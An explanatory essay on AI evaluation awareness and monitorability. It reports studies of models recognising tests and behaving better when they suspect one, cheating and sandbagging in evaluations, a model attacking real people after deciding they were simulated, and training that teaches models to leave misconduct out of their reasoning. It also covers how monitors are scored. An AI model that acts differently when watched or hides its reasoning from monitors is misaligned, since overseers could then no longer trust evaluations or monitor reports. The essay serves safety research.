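### How often do models recognise a test?

Before release, developers test AI models in invented situations, such as one where an agent finds that it could hide a safety violation by falsifying a log. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in such a test. It is stated when the model writes in its chain of thought that the situation looks like a test, and unstated when researchers find signs of it only in the model's activations. Saying that a model suspects a test means only that its processing treats the situation as one, not that it feels suspicion.

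This can happen without the model's developers intending it. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines a part of the training of o3, one of the company's reasoning models, that aimed to improve its abilities and included no tests of its conduct. During that part, the share of runs in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, rose from 2% to 20.6%. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, gave the same 20.6% figure in a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, along with 1 to 2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had almost no evaluation awareness at first but came close to American models within a few months.

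Figures for newer models vary widely with what researchers count. Anthropic has an investigator examine a model's internal states in transcripts of its conduct tests, and a judge then scores whether recognizing the test shaped the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 findings show that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test before its release, according to 凤凰网科技.

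| Model | What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early and late in one part of training | Stated recognition of an alignment test | 2%, then 20.6% |
| Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's audit | Internal signs that recognition shaped a choice | 43% |
| Mythos 5.2, one UK institute test | Considering whether it was a test | 96% |

Considering that a situation might be a test is much weaker than concluding that it is one, and a model can do either without acting differently. A rate of 96% also makes it hard for researchers to compare runs with and without such thoughts, because so few runs lack them.

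Counting statements is difficult because a model may use unexpected words. OpenAI's researchers also tracked "metagaming", their term for any reasoning about grading or oversight that the scenario does not mention. As training continued, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be checking its work. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice these terms, and a search for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed them.

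Metagaming was rare outside tests. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT responses it sampled from real use, although these came from different models. None of the confirmed samples showed the model recognising that it was in real use.

### Does recognition improve conduct?

Zou could compare monitored with unmonitored days but could not make a county believe that a monitored day was unmonitored, or the reverse. Researchers can come close to doing this with a model by editing its chain of thought and letting it continue. In experiments on o3 by Apollo Research and OpenAI, removing the model's statements about being tested raised its rate of covert misconduct from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such statements lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) presents these results as evidence that o3 behaves significantly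 worse when it does not reason about being tested.

The effect was large but partial, since o3 still misbehaved in nearly a fifth of runs after the insertion. Editing the text may also be an imprecise way to change whether the model treats the situation as a test. Inserting a sentence about an evaluation could also make the model give more weight to its rules, and deleting one may leave the suspicion of a test in the activations.

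Anthropic weakened the activation patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview while the models ran. Apollo Research reports that certain kinds of misconduct increased somewhat. The finding supports the o3 result with a different method, although "some increase" is much less than the difference between Volkswagen's emissions in the laboratory and on the road. For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic's published safety documentation gives little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes the model's conduct, or in which direction.

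A small independent experiment found a larger effect in Mythos 5.2's companion model, Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave models a programming task designed to tempt them to cheat, then tested the effect of adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also hardly cheated in most of peralice's other temptation tests, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. This resembles a car whose emissions are low only in the laboratory. But peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers one environment, chosen because it had shown the most telling change in an earlier experiment.

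Other evidence points the opposite way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. During each long task, the agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models behaved worse in the tests. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for improved their conduct substantially, and telling them a false purpose for the test made it substantially worse.

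A model may behave badly because it recognises a test but misreads its purpose. If it takes a safety test for a test of persistence, it may push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. Institutions rarely make this mistake, since the EPA publishes its limits and Volkswagen's engineers knew what the laboratory measured. If models get better at inferring what a test measures, their conduct may become more like Volkswagen's. The change from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 would fit that prediction, but evidence from one environment is not enough to establish it.

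A model can also do harm when it wrongly concludes that a situation is simulated. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so a belief that nothing was real cannot fully explain its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count misconduct as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

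Being monitored differs from being tested because a monitored agent may be doing real work, as a county is on a sampling day. According to 凤凰网科技, the UK institute found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are monitored. In one of the institute's examples, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote markedly less reasoning once they had been told about a monitor. Shorter reasoning gives the monitor less to read, though it is not worse conduct. The American air monitors did not have this problem, because a county could clean its air for a day but could not reduce the information the filter collected.

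### If the model stops mentioning tests

In Apollo Research's tests, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stated that it was in an alignment test in 43% of runs. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, the news site Forkast reports, the figure was 16%. The stated rate is the product of two numbers that nobody observes directly:

stated rate = share of runs in which the model suspects a test × share of those in which it writes this down

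If the newer model was as likely as the older one to write down its suspicion, then it was suspicious 63% less often. If it was suspicious just as often, then it was 63% less likely to write that down. An overseer who sees only the rate cannot tell which explanation is right, as with a fall in flags.

OpenAI faced the same question with o3. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs late in capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had learned not to write about oversight. The other tests do make a general habit of silence about oversight unlikely. In a programming task that was impossible to complete, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test of whether the model would deliberately underperform,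 metagaming more than doubled, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

A model's silence about being tested is only weak evidence that it doesn't suspect a test. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's activations and found unstated evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. If both rates cover the same transcripts, the model stated its suspicion in only about one in nine of the detected cases. Apollo Research describes a later Anthropic method that translates activations into text, which found signs of unstated awareness 16% of the time.

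Internal readings alone cannot settle the question, because a probe may respond to artificial-looking text without detecting anything that affects the model's decisions. Combining them with two other kinds of evidence would in principle distinguish three possibilities.

| The silent model | Internal signs of suspicion | Conduct when researchers weaken those signs | Conduct in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
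| No longer suspects a test | Few | Unchanged | Same as in tests |
| Suspects a test but behaves the same anyway | Many | Unchanged | Same as in tests |
| Suspects a test and behaves better because of it | Many | Worse | Worse than in tests |

Only the last of these resembles the Volkswagen case. Each kind of evidence has weaknesses. Weakening a pattern in the activations might disrupt something unrelated, so researchers also need to weaken other patterns by the same amount and compare the results. They can check a new detection method on runs where the model's text expresses suspicion, and OpenAI is doing this while such text still appears. But a method that works on those runs may miss suspicion that the text doesn't express.

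Evidence from real use can reveal behaviour that tests miss, as road measurements did for diesel cars, but it usually arrives after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's method for approximating that evidence earlier. Researchers take real conversations with a recent model, remove identifying details and have the new model continue from the opening of each one. This gives the new model far fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI has also applied the method to agents that use tools. However, ordinary conversations seldom contain tempting opportunities for serious misconduct, so developers still have to invent those situations, and a model is most likely to recognise invented situations as tests.

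## What is lost when a system is rebuilt to be easy to read?

Targets, audits and inspections usually apply to systems that people built for some other purpose. An overseer with enough power can instead rebuild the system to make it easier to read. A government can move scattered farmers into villages along a road, and an AI developer can train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Rebuilding gives the overseer a clearer view, but it may also remove something the system needed to work.

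The political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott made the best-known case for this worry in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about why so many large state projects harmed the people they were meant to help.

### From the record to the world

In Scott's account, officials in a capital cannot know every village, so they simplify by recording only what they need for tasks such as taxation. In one of his examples, a Welshman told a court that he was John, son of Thomas, son of William, and so on. Neighbours who knew Thomas and William could tell this John from the others, but the court could not, so it made him take a permanent surname.

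The surname also illustrates Scott's next step, in which the state changes the world to fit its records. MacIver, in *Legibility as a relationship*, explains why the state usually gets its way. Before governments standardised weights and measures, each village's measures were clear to the people who used them. A government dealing with many villages had far more translating to do than any one village, and it had the power to make them switch. MacIver concludes that legibility is a relation between a system and a particular reader, so a system can become easier for one reader to follow and harder for another.

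The new arrangement does damage by leaving out practical knowledge that farmers and craftspeople learn by doing and could not easily write down, such as how a particular slope drains after rain. Scott calls this knowledge *metis*, a Greek word for cunning or skill. It never enters the official records, and people who must follow a plan based on those records may no longer be free to use it.

DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, points out that Friedrich Hayek and other Austrian economists made much the same argument against central planning before the Second World War, and finds it odd that Scott largely overlooks them. Hayek argued that planners could never gather what people on the spot know. Scott's cases show that planners can also change a place so much that this knowledge stops being useful.

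Scott accepted some simplification, and agreed that states sometimes need a central role, for instance in vaccination. He thought the worst disasters required four conditions together: a state that imposed an administrative order on nature and society, planners with a "high-modernist" faith that experts could redesign social life scientifically, a government authoritarian enough to force the design on people, and a society too weak to resist.

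### Forests planted to be counted

Scott opens the book with German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, states such as Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from timber, and their foresters drew up tables to estimate how much wood a forest would yield. Old forests of mixed trees fitted the tables badly, so foresters planted new forests of Norway spruce or Scots pine, all of a single age, and cleared the undergrowth.

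According to DeLong's summary, the owners made good money for about a century. But clearing the undergrowth had reduced the number of insects, mammals and birds, and without animals and rotting wood the soil got back fewer of its nutrients. Storms could flatten whole stands of same-age trees, and a pest that attacked one species found food everywhere. Scott cites a forester's estimate that timber production fell by 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce.

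The foresters' timber counts could be accurate throughout, and nobody falsified a figure. The results were good for decades. But the tables left out the conditions that kept the trees growing, and trees grow so slowly that this omission took a human lifetime or more to matter.

Research on forest yields only partly supports this story. *Evidence of productivity changes*, a review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, says that signs of a decline in German spruce appeared in the 1920s but that later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem. In *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, the forester Julian Evans attributes much of the decline in Saxony to planting spruce on unsuitable sites. Neither source discusses Scott, but their findings make his 20 to 30% figure a poor guide to German forests in general. Evans's explanation is partly compatible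 with Scott's, since someone who knew those sites well might have planted something else. It gives less support to the idea that a forest of one species must eventually fail.

Plantations elsewhere also suggest that yields depend heavily on management. In South Australia, the second crop of a pine species grew about 30% less than the first. By 1990 researchers had traced most of the loss to weeds and to burning and clearing practices that removed organic matter. After foresters changed these practices and used better planting stock, later crops outgrew the first. On the main soil type in a Swazi forest, a third crop of pine on the same plots produced 11% more wood than the second, without fertiliser. Chinese fir yields fell by about 10% in the second crop and up to a further 40% in the third, in places where people often removed nearly all the organic matter.

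These cases suggest that simplifying a forest can remove something nobody had listed, but that people can sometimes identify and restore it. The Australian repair took about three decades of research. But the evidence is thin. FAO found only four major studies, and notes that researchers began most comparisons because someone was already worried about yields. European forests now generally grow faster than they did 50 years before the review, but extra carbon dioxide and nitrogen may explain part of this and could hide some soil damage.

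Historians have other doubts. Hölzl and Oosthoek note in *State Forestry in Northern Europe* that German forests had no central administration except under the Nazis and in communist East Germany. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because Scott's story concerns individual German states. More importantly, forests in many European countries had been shrinking under human use, so scientific forestry did not always replace a thriving old forest. Forests often began to recover around the time states took up forestry, but industrialisation also came around then, so the timing does not prove that state forestry caused the recovery. Hölzl and Oosthoek agree with Scott that forestry helped states gain control over land and people.

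### Moving five million Tanzanians

Between 1973 and 1976, Julius Nyerere's government in Tanzania moved about five million rural people into new villages. Nyerere argued that the state could not bring schools, hospitals, clean water or electricity to scattered homesteads. Villages also made it easier for officials to tax people and tell them what to grow.

Many of the new villages stood on poor soil, or beside all-weather roads where the land was unfamiliar to the farmers or did not suit their crops. People lived too far from their fields to guard them or control pests. Crowding encouraged cholera and livestock disease, and keeping herds in one place ruined the grazing. DeLong quotes Scott's view that the state's weakness and the peasants' resistance, including flight, smuggling and foot-dragging, limited the damage. Scott's fourth condition was therefore only partly met, which may help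 explain why Tanzania did not suffer famine on the scale that followed Soviet collectivisation.

Critics dispute what the cases prove, though few defend these schemes. The economist Paul Seabright, in *The Aestheticising Vice*, thinks Scott is telling stories and that he seems unaware of the biases this brings. The political scientist David Laitin similarly objected in a 1999 review that someone who can choose examples from all of history will easily find ones that fit. Scott doesn't count the projects that made a society more legible and did little harm, so his book cannot show how often such projects cause harm.

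Critics also disagree about the cause. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* compares Scott's four conditions to a list of causes of wildfire that includes dry weather, strong winds and a committed arsonist. The arsonist stands for authoritarianism, which the reviewer thinks deserves most of the blame. Russell Hardin, a political theorist, argued in 2001 that Soviet collective farms failed because of bad incentives. A farmer who cannot keep the harvest has little reason to work hard, however much the planners know about the soil. Scott's worst cases combine coercion, bad incentives and ignorance of local conditions, so we cannot tell from them how much harm legibility would do without coercion and bad incentives.

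There is better evidence that legible records can help the people they describe. Sonja Fagernäs's *Papers, Please!* (2014) studied American states that began requiring birth registration in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Laws setting a minimum working age were about twice as effective at reducing child labour among children born under a registration law, because employers and inspectors could check a child's age. Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang's *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity* (2017) measured how legible a country's population was by the accuracy of the ages in its census, and found that more legible countries tended to collect more tax and provide more public goods. A capable state may also run a better census, so this comparison does not establish which came first. On a smaller scale, customers' purchase records in Ecuador similarly revealed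 sales that companies had not declared.

Scott's argument applies much more strongly to changes that reorganise people's lives than to those that mainly record them. Villagisation changed where people lived and how they farmed, while birth registration added a record and left family life much as it was.

### Work arranged for the auditor

Organisations can remake themselves to be easy to read without a dictator forcing them to. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, described this in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely judge teaching or medical care directly, so they check whether the organisation has written objectives and procedures, and records showing that staff followed them. An organisation that wants to pass must create these, so Power argued that audits require organisations to become auditable as well as examining them.

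Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. Sometimes the audit system has little to do with the work. A small office produces the documents, the auditors approve them, and everyone else carries on as before. The organisation looks readable, but its records contain little information about what it does. In other cases the audit changes the work itself, which Power called colonisation. A researcher might choose short projects because an assessor can count the resulting papers, or a nurse might spend time on forms instead of patients. The records may then be accurate, but the work is worse. Power supported this with argument and examples but did not measure how much performance suffered.

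*The Transparency Paradox* (Ethan Bernstein, 2012) reports a factory experiment that measured one drawback of being visible. The site was then the world's second-largest mobile phone factory, in southern China, where managers could see along the open assembly lines. Bernstein placed three students on the lines as ordinary workers. They learned that experienced workers had found better ways of doing the job but went back to the official method, or hid what they were doing, when managers came by. Explaining an unapproved method would have taken time and might have got the workers into trouble.

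Bernstein then had curtains put up around four randomly chosen lines. Over the following months, their output of defect-free products rose by 10 to 15% compared with lines that stayed open. The curtains hid the workers' methods from people outside the line, but the workers could still see one another and the factory still counted each line's output. He concluded that privacy let workers experiment, share improvements and avoid the effort of performing for observers.

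The experiment covered a few lines in one factory, and workers may have responded partly to the special attention. Later work on open-plan offices points in a similar direction. Bernstein and Stephen Turban (2018) found that when two large companies removed their office walls, employees' face-to-face interaction fell by about 70%, but they did not directly establish how this affected the quality of the work.

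In the phone factory, open lines reduced output and also gave managers a less accurate view of how people worked. Putting up curtains there resembles leaving a model's reasoning free of penalties, though this comparison is an inference. An important difference is that the curtains stopped managers from looking, whereas OpenAI still reads the reasoning it avoids penalising.

### Models that must decide through named concepts

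AI developers can build readability into a model's structure. An ordinary image classifier turns an image into an answer through many unnamed internal steps. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues split this process in two. The first part of the model uses the image to estimate a value for each concept on a list that people chose in advance. The second part computes the answer from those estimates alone.

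They tested this on knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. A doctor who disagrees with the model about a bone spur can correct that value and see how the diagnosis changes, which an ordinary classifier does not allow. The bottleneck models graded the X-rays about as well as ordinary models. On birds, the best bottleneck model was about 80% accurate, compared with about 82% for a standard model. Training the bottleneck model's two parts separately reduced its accuracy to about 76%.

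These figures would be a modest sacrifice for a readable decision if the names accurately described the concepts. But the second part of the model usually receives each concept as a number between 0 and 1, and the exact number can carry information that the name does not describe. Researchers call this leakage.

Suppose that two equally common bird species both have black wings. The model gives "black wings" a value of 0.7 for one species and 0.9 for the other. A person reading these values would conclude in both cases that the wings are probably black. The second part of the model can use the difference to name the right species every time. A truthful "yes" for both would have left it guessing. Information theory gives a way to measure this:

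*I*(*ĉ*; *y* | *c*)

Here *c* is the true concept, *ĉ* is the value the model gives it and *y* is the correct answer. The expression measures how much someone who already knows the true concept can learn about the answer from the model's value. It is zero if the value adds nothing, and one bit in the bird example. It can be much larger, because a yes-or-no concept can carry at most one bit, but a value written to two decimal places can carry more than six.

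In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd numbers from even ones using just two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. For a 7 or an 8, the correct answer to both is no, which gives no clue to whether the digit is odd. Yet the model's values for the two concepts predicted whether digits were odd or even well above chance.

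Leakage also undermines people's ability to correct these models, which is what makes them attractive. If a doctor changes a bone-spur value from 0.7 to 1, the change also erases whatever other information the 0.7 encoded, so the diagnosis may get worse even though the doctor was right about the bone spur.

This can happen without the model hiding anything, because training rewards the right answer and the unused precision in the concept values offers a way to reach it. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) traced part of the problem to concept lists that omit something the task needs. They reduced leakage by using strict yes-or-no concepts, and recovered much of the lost accuracy by adding a separate channel for information the list did not cover. Readers still cannot interpret that channel, but they know it is there, and the named concepts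 become more reliable.

Later researchers have extended these models to language. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) built models that matched ordinary ones on tasks such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. Writing text takes far more than a short list of concepts, so their text-writing model also has an unnamed layer, which training discourages from carrying the named concepts. The basic problem remains open. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training a value to predict a concept has never prevented it from encoding other things.

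Leakage is direct evidence that a readable form in an AI system can carry hidden content. The concept values contain extra information that their names don't describe, so even a reader who checks every entry on the list can miss it. This evidence comes from models much smaller and simpler than the leading ones, which developers do not build this way. The evidence about chains of thought is mostly about omission. In the experiments where a grader penalised the reasoning, the text left out misconduct that it had previously mentioned.

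### Training for answers that a weaker model can check

A developer can also train a model to write more readable solutions without changing its structure. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They started by observing that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its written solutions harder for people to check.

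The method uses a strong model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover then trains in two roles: a helpful one, rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a sneaky one, rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier next trains on the new solutions, including the misleading ones, and the cycle repeats. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover's solutions became more accurate and easier to check.

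The effect carried over to people. As training went on, human judges working under a time limit became better at assessing the helpful prover's solutions but worse at assessing the sneaky prover's, so the same process had also produced more convincing errors. A clear solution is therefore reassuring only if the reader knows that the model learned the helpful role.

Readability also reduced accuracy. The helpful prover improved only about half as much as a model trained only for correct answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. This is the most direct evidence from AI that making work readable can make it worse, and the bird classifier's lower accuracy is a milder example. In both cases, unlike in the forest, the researchers saw the loss immediately in the score they were already measuring and could decide whether to accept it. A closer match to Scott's account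 would be a model that keeps its score but becomes worse at something nobody tested. The researchers did not look for such a loss in any of these experiments.

The problems were also easy by current standards, and the study came out before reasoning models were in wide use. Its training targeted the solutions a model shows readers, whereas developers of reasoning models have mostly left the long chain of thought before the answer ungraded. Whether weaker readers can follow that chain of thought is now a separate research question.

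### Can weaker models follow stronger ones?

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They collected 84,396 chains of thought and had two small models try to finish each problem from progressively longer beginnings of the chain. They call the small models' accuracy, averaged over these beginnings, transfer utility. It is high when a chain of thought contains steps that a weaker model can use, and low when the strong model skips them.

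They also asked small monitors to judge whether full solutions were correct. The table shows the four most accurate models. Its last column covers mathematics problems that most of the models had failed. The score combines the share of wrong solutions a monitor caught with the share of its flags that were right, with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility, out of 12 | Monitor's score |
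|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9th | 0.63 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd | 0.85 |

Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that strong models differ greatly in how easy they are to follow, and that a developer cannot infer this from their accuracy. The paper overstates these results when it emphasises that the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility, since two of the four most accurate models were among the easiest to follow. It reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, but the 12 overall rankings alone give only about −0.17, which is too weak to establish a trend among so few models.

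Length explains some of the difference. The two GPT-OSS models wrote relatively briefly, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 wrote at length and often repeated themselves. But the transfer rankings remained fairly similar when Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, and when they removed any text after the correct answer first appeared. They did not test human readers, who might well prefer the shorter text. MacIver's point about legibility applies here, because a chain of thought that helps a small model may be tedious for a person.

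Whether transfer utility helps a monitor depends on the subject. In mathematics, monitors raised fewer false alarms about models with high transfer utility and caught more of their errors. In logic puzzles, they raised fewer false alarms but did not catch more errors. In science, the advantage disappeared after adjusting for length, probably because a small monitor that does not know the relevant facts cannot check them, however clearly the stronger model sets out its steps.

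These findings are correlations across models that differ in many other respects, so they do not show whether making a model's reasoning easier to follow would improve monitoring, or how much, if at all, it would reduce performance. Existing training probably does little to encourage readable reasoning. When Roytburg and colleagues scored correct solutions with three open reward models, the scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility. There is some reason to think the loss in performance could be small. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) trained models on how well their reasoning transferred and improved their abilities, though they did not show that the reasoning became more legible. To measure the loss properly, a developer would have to train the same model with and without a reward for readable reasoning, then compare the two on both tasks that the reward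 covered and tasks that it did not.

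## Can a readable state decouple when nobody acts on it?

In the cases so far, someone with power used a record or rearranged the work to make it readable. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how an organisation's formal procedures can separate from its work even when nobody does either. *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) argues that organisations often adopt departments, job titles and written procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. These often have little to do with how the work gets done, although the usual explanation was that they help people coordinate complicated work. A university may keep a department that few students choose, because it would look incomplete without one. Looking proper gives an organisation legitimacy, which helps it attract money, staff and public support.

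The procedures outsiders expect often suit the work badly, because they are general while patients and pupils differ, and because some expectations may conflict. An organisation that followed every procedure would work less well, but one that openly dropped them would lose support. Meyer and Rowan thought that many organisations avoid this choice by keeping the procedures on paper while staff use their own judgement. They called this decoupling. Managers avoid inspecting the work closely, since that might expose the gap, and people assume that everyone is competent and acting in good faith. In related work on American schools, Meyer and Rowan described administrators who carefully tracked teachers' qualifications but seldom checked what happened in lessons.

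Campbell's laws require pressure on a measure, but Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling does not. A school gains legitimacy from having a curriculum, whatever its records contain, so it has no reason to improve or falsify the figures in them. The gap between what is prescribed and what is taught can also exist from the day the school adopts the curriculum, in which case the record reveals little from the start, rather than less over time. The account still requires an audience that cares whether the procedure exists, but nobody has to read the results.

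Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell divided decoupling into two types in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but does not follow it. Some large American companies, for instance, pleased investors by announcing share buybacks that they then did not carry out. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation follows the rule, often using considerable resources, but the rule does little to achieve its purpose. A charity might collect every statistic its evaluation policy requires without learning whether it helps anyone. Bromley and Powell argued that means–ends decoupling becomes more common as outside scrutiny grows, because organisations find it harder to ignore their own rules. An inspector who checks only whether staff follow the rules would catch the companies' failure but miss the charity's.

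A language model's written reasoning and the computation behind its answer can also separate because different pressures shape them. Meyer and Rowan's motive does not carry over, since a model has no need for legitimacy. The comparison with institutions is an inference, as is a rough parallel with Bromley and Powell's two types. A model may write a plan and do something else, or it may write steps that make no difference to its answer. In an example of the second type from Du and colleagues, adding a cue to questions about personal disputes left most responses without any step that affected the answer, although nobody was scoring the reasoning.

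### How a reward for the answer changes the reasoning

OpenAI's experiment with a coding agent showed that penalising a model's reasoning directly can teach the model to leave its misconduct out of that reasoning. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that grading only the final output may not be enough to prevent this. One reason is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so training the output to look harmless can also change the reasoning.

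The other reason comes from how reinforcement learning assigns credit. Let *x* be the prompt, *z* the chain of thought, *o* the output and *R*(*o*) the score, which depends on the output alone. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, each attempt changes the weights in proportion to

*R*(*o*) × [∇log *P*(*z* | *x*) + ∇log *P*(*o* | *x*, *z*)]

The first term in the brackets is the change that would make the chain of thought more likely, and the second is the change that would make the output more likely. The score multiplies both terms, so it changes how likely the chain of thought is, even though the grader never reads it.

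Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model openly discusses a forbidden shortcut in half of its chains of thought. Its answer reveals the shortcut 80% of the time when it does and 20% of the time when it doesn't. The grader reads only the answer and deducts one point if it reveals the shortcut. The model therefore loses 0.8 points on average when it discusses the shortcut and 0.2 when it doesn't, so training makes open discussion less frequent. If each update cut the odds of open discussion by 6%, its share would fall from a half to about 4% after 50 updates.

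Drori and colleagues tried two remedies. One applies the penalty for a bad-looking output only to the second term, so that the penalty no longer changes the reasoning directly. The other uses separate models to write the reasoning and the output, so that habits learned in one are less likely to spread to the other. Both gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. But developers can't remove the pressure by no longer grading outputs, because grading outputs is how they train a model to be useful.

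The reasoning changes because it comes before something that people grade, even though nobody uses the reasoning itself to make a decision or wants it for show. Neither Campbell nor Meyer and Rowan describe quite this process.

### What ordinary training did in 2025

To measure whether this happens to a noticeable degree in ordinary training, researchers can't rely on a model's reasoning to know what it did. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, from December 2025, uses three kinds of test to find that out.

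An *intervention* test changes one thing in the prompt to see whether the model's behaviour changes. In one example, the model answers a cybersecurity question with and without a sentence saying that developers will not release it if they discover it has advanced cybersecurity knowledge. If the model gives more wrong answers with the sentence, the sentence must be responsible, and a monitor should be able to find signs of its influence in the reasoning. Researchers can't tell whether any single wrong answer was deliberate, so they compare many. They also tell the monitor that the sentence was present in both versions, so that it has to judge from what the model wrote.

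A *process* test uses problems with only a few possible solutions. If a model correctly solves a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem, the monitor looks for that theorem in the model's reasoning. An *outcome-property* test uses situations where the result shows what the model did. If a model's code passes the tests for an impossible programming task, the model must have subverted the tests.

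The researchers score a monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it catches by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. In the invented example of 1,000 tasks, where flags fell from 100 to 40 whether the reading had decoupled or conduct had improved, the scores would be:

| | Misconduct caught | Clean conduct cleared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before overseers act | 80% | 98% | 0.78 |
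| Afterwards, if the reading decouples | 20% | 98% | 0.20 |
| Afterwards, if conduct improves | 80% | 98% | 0.78 |

The score distinguishes two outcomes that the number of flags cannot, but it doesn't measure how much information a monitor provides. Half of the decoupled monitor's flags are still right, in a set where only 10% of tasks involve misconduct. Yet it scores lower than a monitor that guessed at random, which would score 0.25, because it misses so much of the misconduct.

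Most of the models tested could be monitored fairly easily, though not perfectly. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even at the largest scale then in use. This null result is stronger evidence than many, because the tests did detect the damage when the researchers deliberately penalised the reasoning in other training runs.

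At the end of 2025, then, ordinary training did not seem to be causing much decoupling. But if larger models need less written reasoning to do the same work, they leave less for a monitor to read, even if nobody has penalised what they write. In the results, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. It also used more computing power, which the researchers call a monitorability tax.

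### Solving problems without written reasoning

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of what changes a model's monitorability during development, from pretraining (its first training on large amounts of text) to later reinforcement learning. As proxies for monitorability, the study used how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control that reasoning when asked. OpenAI calls both imperfect, since a model that could leave something out may still write it down. Proxies are still useful because researchers can measure monitorability directly only when a model shows the behavior the monitor is meant to detect, and well-behaved models seldom provide examples of misconduct.

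Researchers measure a model's ability without written reasoning by having it answer immediately and comparing its results with people's. The 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks the model gets right half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 collections of problems. The horizon doubled about once a year and had reached roughly three minutes. Redwood Research suggests companies use this horizon as a minimum estimate of the reasoning a model could hide from a monitor.

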